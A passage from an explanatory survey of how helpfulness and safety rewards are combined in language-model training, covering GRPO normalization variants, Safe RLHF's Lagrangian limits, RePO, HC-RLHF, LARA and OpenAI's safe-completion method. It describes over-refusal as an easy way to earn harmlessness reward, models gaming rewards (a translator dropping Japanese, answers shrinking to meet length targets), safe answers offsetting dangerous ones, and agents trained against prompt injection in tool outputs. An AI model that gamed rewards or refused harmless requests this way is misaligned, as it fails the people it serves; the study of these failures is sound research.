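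The weighted sum never selects the compromise because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes. If the compromise scored (0.6, 0.6), any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A developer who tries many weights and sees the model jump from reckless to evasive might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

A policy can also randomize between the extreme answers. If it gives each one half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both. Language models randomize by nature, and the usual training objective is an average, so this can look like an improvement. But a user who gets one answer has a 50% chance of getting one with a safety score of zero.

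Transforming each answer's scores before averaging them can change which answer ranks highest. If the scores are probabilities of being good enough, the log-sigmoid method gives the third answer a combined probability of 0.16 and each extreme a probability of zero. It therefore selects the compromise, which no choice of weights in a plain average could do.

### Putting rewards on one scale

Much recent work addresses the problem of reward scale within GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method. For each prompt, the model being trained generates a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then normalize the total.

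When separate rewards are added together, the one that varies most dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

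Researchers saw the effect in a model trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. One English "translation" scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers normalized each reward separately before adding them, a language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

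Adding rewards before normalizing them also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two answers and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. In one group the answers' totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the better answer meets one requirement in the first and two in the second. Normalizing each reward separately gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that ordinary GRPO treats any two reward combinations with the same weighted total alike.

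GDPO normalizes each reward within its group, adds the results and then normalizes the sum across the whole batch. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an image generator trained on two very different signals, a Bradley–Terry preference score and a checklist with each item scored 0 or 1. Training on either signal alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO improved both.

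None of these experiments set helpfulness against harmlessness, where separate normalization carries a particular risk because it discards the size of differences between scores. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that it gives a reward more weight on prompts where that reward varies little. Suppose that four answers to a harmless question have harmlessness scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The differences are probably noise, but the last answer gets the same advantage, 1.16, as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. If a vague or evasive answer tends to score slightly higher, training will reinforce it.

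Normalization also limits the penalty for a severely harmful answer. If three of the four answers tie and one is worse, the worst gets −1.5 whether it is slightly rude or explains how to poison someone. A developer who normalizes safety scores may therefore need a separate rule for severe harm.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds the raw rewards as GRPO does, but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards instead of their spread. For any one prompt, this changes the strength of the update but not its direction, so a reward with a large scale can still dominate the sum.

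Their experiments did include a conflict between usefulness and safety. AI agents had to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. One reward was 1 if the agent completed the task, the other if the attack failed. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two test sets that it had not trained on were:

| | Before training | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
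|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack (Agent Security Bench) | 64.75% | 30.00% | 59.75% |
| Successful attacks (InjecAgent) | 36.17% | 13.53% | 6.17% |

GRPO made the agent safer but less than half as useful, a loss that CorrGRPO mostly avoided. Both rewards were either 0 or 1 and had equal weights, so differences in scale probably explain little of this. CorrGRPO's advantage may come from its different emphasis on individual prompts. But for the newer Qwen3-8B, the two methods had nearly the same combined score on AgentDojo, the environment used for training.

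### When one objective falls as the others rise

Objectives can still work against each other when their rewards are on equal scales. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and leaves them open to the same interference during updates.

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining objectives, from fixed weights to methods that adjust the weights or the updates during training. In the main experiment, they trained small models on mathematics problems with three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the correct final answer. The clarity reward required a marked answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. The conciseness reward required an answer shorter than the average so far in training.

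They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. They ran ten methods, including their own remedy, on three models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. The table shows the final results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on each reward alone and on all three with equal weights.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
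|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

With all three rewards, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell as the answers got shorter. It fell much less when accuracy was the only reward, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives. Similarly, on other tasks, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens while the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%, and news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

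Part of this comes from the design of the conciseness reward. Its target is a running average, so as answers get shorter, the target drops and the model has to shorten them again. The result also depends on the model. Under the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives together, and only fixed equal weights led to interference.

Lu and Jiang explain the effect with a covariance law. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in an objective's average reward $r_m$ is approximately

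$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is taken over the policy's own answers to a prompt. An objective improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. If they tend to do badly on it, the objective gets worse while the combined score rises.

Giving an objective a positive weight does not guarantee that training will improve it. Suppose a developer normalizes the helpfulness and harmlessness scores and gives them weights of 1 and 0.3, and the two scores have a correlation of −0.5 across answers. The covariance between harmlessness and the combined score is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a small update toward a higher combined score makes the model less harmless. The weight on harmlessness would have to exceed 0.5 for training to improve it.

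Positive correlations distort the weights in the other direction, because adding the rewards counts their overlap more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by whitening the rewards, which makes them uncorrelated, before adding them. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward in all ten paired runs but didn't improve accuracy on new problems. When two rewards are nearly identical, whitening can reverse the reward with the smaller weight. In a mathematics experiment where the correlation was about 0.98, the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

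The covariance law describes a single step, and it doesn't explain everything that Lu and Jiang observed. In a test of following instructions, the covariance for helpfulness (measured by word count) was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell, as the law predicts. But in the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. They suggest that in such cases training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, depending on the model's internal geometry. Their mathematics gives conditions under which training avoids stalling, but doesn't establish that stalling caused the declines.

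One proposed remedy, COVER, monitors each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight when the covariance drops below a target, but never lowers it. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. That target was so far above the usual covariance that COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. A target within the usual range didn't help, so the result may show mainly that accuracy needed a larger weight. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse of the news summaries.

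The experiments also provide little evidence about safety. Lu and Jiang included a safety dataset, but they measured harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language, and the model already scored 0.999 before training.

Changing weights can also fail when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct mathematics and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model maximized it within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped. Halving its weight made little difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

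In safety training, the harmlessness reward is often the easy one to earn, because a refusal earns it on almost any prompt. On harmless prompts, a developer could give this reward only to answers that are also helpful. Refusing a harmless question would then earn nothing, but the developer would need a reliable way to tell which prompts are harmless.

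## Treating safety as a limit and maximizing helpfulness within it

A developer can set a limit on harm and train the policy to be as helpful as possible within it, instead of deciding in advance how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models from other areas of reinforcement learning.

### Separate labels and a cost model

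Researchers at Peking University had workers first mark each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

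The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, which gives an answer a higher score the more harmful it is. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer in a pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which the Bradley–Terry loss alone doesn't do.

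Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ was 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two. They also kept the usual KL penalty.

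### How the multiplier moves

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

At any given moment, the policy is training on a weighted sum, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Unlike a fixed weight, however, $\lambda$ changes during training according to the rule

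$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\bar{C}_k - \tau\big)$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the policy can give two answers. Answer A has reward 3 and cost 2, and answer B has reward 1.5 and cost −1.

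| Multiplier | Answer A: 3 − 2λ | Answer B: 1.5 + λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Training favours A when the multiplier is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.3 and the policy always gives A. The average cost is then 2, so the multiplier rises. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the value Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, the multiplier passes 0.5 after 17 updates. The policy then shifts towards B until the average cost drops below zero and the multiplier starts to fall.

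The best policy under this limit still gives answer A a third of the time and B otherwise, which makes the average cost exactly zero and the average reward 2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier settles at about 0.52.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of answers that workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on people's head-to-head comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

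The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights each sacrificed one objective, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value leads to the same best policy. In practice, Safe RLHF has the advantage of finding the weight during training and adjusting it as the policy changes.

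### When safe answers offset dangerous ones

A model can meet a limit on average cost even when some of its answers are dangerous. If one answer has a cost of +4 and three have a cost of −2, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the first answer is unsafe. The model can even offset further dangerous answers by making its refusals stricter. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

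A model can meet an average limit while many of its answers are unsafe. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, enforced the same kind of limit without reinforcement learning. They relabelled pairs of answers according to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then trained the policy directly on the new preferences. The version they considered best had an average cost of −0.58, within the limit of zero, but a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, almost half of the answers would be unsafe. Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

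Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average. The four costs become 4, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1, so safe answers can no longer offset the dangerous one. The training objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

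In each step, the policy generates a batch of answers, and the cost model classifies each as safe or unsafe. Every answer is scored for helpfulness, and unsafe ones also incur the cost penalty. The multiplier then grows in proportion to the average excess cost. It never falls, because the excess is never negative, but the researchers cap it to keep training stable.

Peng and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to limiting the cost of every answer. However, the proof lets the multiplier grow without limit, while the algorithm caps it. A language model also gives almost any text a tiny probability, so no real policy can rule out every unsafe answer. RePO is therefore better understood as strengthening the penalty on unsafe answers than as guaranteeing that there won't be any.

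It did work better than Safe RLHF in the researchers' tests. The table shows the percentage of answers that the cost model and GPT-4 each judged safe, using different sets of prompts.

| Model and judge | Before | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0 | 45.9 | 68.6 |

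The average reward rose slightly with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF, so the extra safety didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind. But the table uses the same cost model that guided training, and that model gave much higher safety rates than GPT-4 did. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning, with a limit for each training example.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks at the whole spread of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy's answers and those of a reference model's answers from lowest to highest, then compares them rank by rank. It then requires the new policy's costs to be lower by a set total amount. The developer can give more weight to the highest costs, for example for a medical assistant. In the researchers' tests, RAD's answers were more harmless than Safe RLHF's and about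 as helpful.

However, RAD's formula counts only the ranks where the new policy improves. Suppose the reference model's four costs are all 1 and the new policy's are −2, −2, −2 and 4. The formula counts the improvements as 3, 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2.25, so the policy passes a requirement of 2 even though its worst answer has become more harmful. Putting most of the weight on the highest costs would prevent this, but the developer has to choose that weighting.

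### Testing the model before returning it

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a model can seem to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts for a final test. During training, it adds a safety margin to the estimated cost, so that the model is more likely to pass. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost from the unused prompts:

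$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the result is "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is zero, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the test answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. With 400 answers, the bound is about −0.18, so the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound rises to about +0.14 and the model fails, because the sample is too small to rule out an average above zero.

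The method is guaranteed to have at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. This guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. New jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, would violate the second assumption. The guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as safe, although a developer who then keeps the old model may be no better off. Because the guarantee applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset dangerous ones.

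In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. That is consistent with the guarantee, but so few trials can't rule out a true failure rate of 9%. Every model passed its final test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches bad models. In a separate comparison with one run per limit, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. For helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

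### A penalty that stays fixed

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the Lagrangian method's guarantees hold only on average over the course of training, while the developer releases one final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) responds to this problem with a modified Lagrangian method whose final policy provably converges. Pandit and colleagues instead drop the moving multiplier and use a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

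$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a policy can gain at most $R_{\max}$ by breaking the limit, so a penalty of $\lambda = R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best policy within $\epsilon$ of the limit. For example, with rewards of up to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, $\lambda$ would be 100. The published theorem also covers rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, but that doubles the possible gain, so the penalty would have to double.

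The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The researchers also chose a moderate penalty by experiment instead of calculating it from the formula. The objective resembles RePO's but averages the costs before removing negative values. For the four answers with costs of 4, −2, −2 and −2, the average is below zero, so there is no penalty. Their cost model reduces this problem by scoring answers from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer can't offset much. Even so, an average limit of 0.1 would allow one answer at 0.9 for every eight at 0.

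Pandit and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's cost model because they found that it reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They blame the ranking loss, arguing that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels as answers per prompt increase. But the Safe RLHF loss that Dai and colleagues published counts an answer's safety label once for every comparison that includes the answer, so the labels keep their relative weight, and the training data may be a likelier cause.

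Whatever the cause, the original cost model wrongly rejected many safe answers. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, it rated only 94 as safe. The new cost model rated 786 as safe. Human experts agreed on 714 of those and judged the other 72, about 9%, unsafe.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new policy beat Safe RLHF 602 to 503 on helpfulness and 677 to 455 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. On 120 jailbreak prompts, it gave 14 unsafe answers, compared with 98 from Safe RLHF, according to the new cost model. Because the new policy differed in both its cost model and its penalty, these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

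### Setting the multiplier without retraining

A developer can also apply a limit while the model generates its answer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe one version, LARA, in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes 20 answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. To choose $\lambda$ beforehand, they had an existing model write 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all for reward and cost. They then calculated the smallest $\lambda$ that would keep the average cost within the limit. A simple search is enough, because raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost.

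The researchers prove that, with enough prompts and answers, the estimated multiplier is close to the ideal one. The proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, and that the cost still varies enough between answers to identify a single best multiplier. The multiplier is tied to the average limit only for methods that choose between complete answers. For methods that steer the model word by word, it is a rule of thumb. The limit may also be exceeded if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. As a precaution, the researchers used a value near the top of the multiplier's estimated range.

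The method is cheap to adjust, but it can only choose from answers the model already writes. Choosing the best of 20 did about as well as SafeDPO, a method that retrains the model, while Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance. For Llama 3.2-3B, the researchers tried a series of thresholds:

| Threshold for average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
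| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none possible | – |

### What the threshold means

The multiplier is effectively the amount of reward the system gives up to reduce cost by one point. Developers don't have to choose it directly, because the threshold they set determines it. In the table, moving the threshold from −4.25 to −4.50 makes the multiplier ten times as large. Developers should therefore check the resulting multiplier before settling on a threshold, since a small change may reduce helpfulness far more than they intended.

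It is also hard to say what an average cost of −4 means for users. HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, without the safety labels that gave zero its meaning in Safe RLHF. The LARA experiments used a threshold of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, set according to each model's starting costs. Meeting these limits doesn't show that either model is safe, or which is safer. When GPT-4o-mini judged the Llama answers, its harmlessness ratings barely changed with the multiplier. The LARA paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, but the cost model may also be measuring differences that have little practical importance.

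A limit on the *rate* of harmful answers is easier to understand, if the scorer estimates the rate correctly. To test what happens when it doesn't, Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful answers to harmful prompts and 10% on refusals of harmless prompts. Another language model estimated both rates. If its estimate of a rate is too high by $b$, training aims for a true rate of the limit minus $b$.

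The scorer estimated a refusal rate of 18% on answers where the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, although the model hardly ever refused a harmless prompt. The limits reduced harmful answers to new adversarial prompts only slightly, from 8.9% in ordinary training without limits to 7.6%. An error in the other direction can make a limit appear satisfied from the start, so that it has no effect.

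Han corrected the estimates using about 200 labelled answers for each question put to the scorer. Harmful answers fell to 4.8%, while the refusal rate on 100 new harmless prompts was 4.0%, up from 1.3% without limits. Han applied the correction only to the penalty and the comparison with the limit. The basic reward kept the original scores, which ranked answers well even though their average was wrong.

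Han also found that ordinary GRPO can cancel the multiplier. On a harmful prompt, the reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. A larger multiplier increases the differences between the answers' rewards, but GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, which has grown by the same factor. In these runs, the multiplier climbed above 3 while the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than without a limit. Leaving out the division, or normalizing reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier, prevents this.

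Even a well-calibrated limit applies only to the prompts used in training. In another set of Han's runs, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on new adversarial prompts. Stricter limits made the model safer, but the model trained with the 5% limit still exceeded it on these prompts.

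## Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

When training limits a model's average harm, the model can offset a dangerous answer with several very safe ones. OpenAI used a different method, called safe-completion training, for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this method, which scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores.

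### Judging the answer instead of the request

Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then answer it in full or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The researchers asked o3, an earlier reasoning model, for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework charge from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased the request as an engineering calculation, but refused when they asked it to "tell me how" to do the same thing.

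GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

Safe-completion training starts with fine-tuning on sample answers. OpenAI adds its written safety rules to a prompt and has a reasoning model consult them before answering. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the original prompt without the rules, so it has to learn to apply them from memory. OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but with only two options, to comply or to refuse. The new model learns three response modes:

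- A direct answer, for a harmless request.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail when the rules restrict a topic but don't forbid it.
- A refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model can't help and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour. Under the old rules, the model had to refuse if a prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing. Now the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' usual methods in broad terms. The model should still take the request into account. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, it should refuse even a general question that the rules would otherwise allow.

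### Multiplying the two scores

In the reinforcement learning stage, Yuan and colleagues use two reward models, each with scores from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully follows the rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer helps in either of two ways. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's wider goals and well-being, for example with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is

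$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose the policy can answer the fireworks request in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but risky | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Partial and safe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The partial answer ranks first under both the sum and the product. The risky answer and the bare refusal tie under the sum, but the risky answer ranks higher under the product, so multiplying doesn't always favour caution.

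The product does change how much reward the policy gains by adding detail. If extra detail raises helpfulness by 0.05, the sum rises by 0.05 for any answer. The product rises by 0.05 for the partial answer but by only 0.01 for the risky one. The product is zero for a completely unsafe answer, however helpful it is. Like the log-sigmoid sum described earlier, the product works as a soft logical AND.

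Indirect helpfulness gives the policy a better alternative to the risky answer. If the refusal explains the danger and offers the supplier checklist, its helpfulness might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which would make its reward 0.4, more than twice that of the risky answer. Bai and colleagues wanted such answers in 2022, but their data contained almost none. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a different solution for one of Alibaba's small models, a reward that combines safety, helpfulness and a low refusal rate.

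Multiplying also removes part of the scale problem that affects sums. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking still depends on where zero lies on the helpfulness scale. Adding 0.1 to every helpfulness score in the table would give the risky answer and the bare refusal the same reward, 0.20.

Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness while adhering strictly to the safety rules, but their formula is less strict. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the fully compliant partial answer.

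A developer can prevent this with a threshold. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), a method for controlling a chatbot's behaviour through its prompts, computes its reward as a weighted product of quality and safety, but sets it to zero when safety is too low. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training AI agents that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and scores safe ones by helpfulness. It also rewards safe search queries and penalizes unsafe ones, because an agent can do something risky before it writes its final answer.

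With a threshold, the policy earns no extra reward for making a very unsafe answer slightly less unsafe. Near the threshold, a small scoring error can also determine whether an answer earns a good reward or none. OpenAI's product of the safety and helpfulness scores changes gradually, which avoids both problems but allows minor violations.

### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same remaining data.

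The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and generated four answers to each with both models. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe. It also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, but the average helpfulness scores include only the safe answers.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model that learns to explain its refusals will score higher even if it gives no more of what the user asked for.

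Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were generally less severe. Even so, a model that tries to give a malicious user something useful has more opportunities to reveal too much than one that just refuses.

Human reviewers also compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. On 620 separate biology prompts, the automated grader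 rated the two models equally safe but scored the safe-completion model about half a point higher on helpfulness.

This is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole. But the researchers changed the fine-tuning examples and the reward together, so the comparison can't show how much the multiplication contributed. Measuring its contribution would require training another model on the same examples with a sum as the reward.

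### o3 and GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the difference in their results.

GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

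The models differed most in how severe their failures were on the biology prompts. Another automated grader judged the potential harm of each unsafe answer without using OpenAI's rules. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI used safe-completion training for every GPT-5 model, with mixed results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster model, gpt-5-main, handled illicit requests more safely than its predecessor GPT-4o, which the company attributes to the new method. But it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content by hand and considered the violations minor. The method may help less in these areas because most dual-use requests are about illicit acts.

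### What the scores can miss

Averaging helpfulness over safe answers alone can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely, with an average helpfulness of 3.0. Its successor gives the same 80 answers but also turns ten unsafe answers into safe ones that score 2. The average drops to 2.9, although the successor is safer. Conversely, if a model starts answering difficult prompts unsafely, its average can rise because the low-scoring safe answers it used to give no longer count. In the controlled comparison, safety was mostly equal or better, so this effect probably doesn't explain the gain in helpfulness.

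A combined score that includes every answer avoids this problem but can hide a loss of safety. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models with a reward model that developers can adjust to different safety requirements, then evaluates them by multiplying safety by helpfulness. Gains in this combined score often came from greater helpfulness, while safety stayed about the same or fell slightly. Developers should therefore also report the two scores separately.

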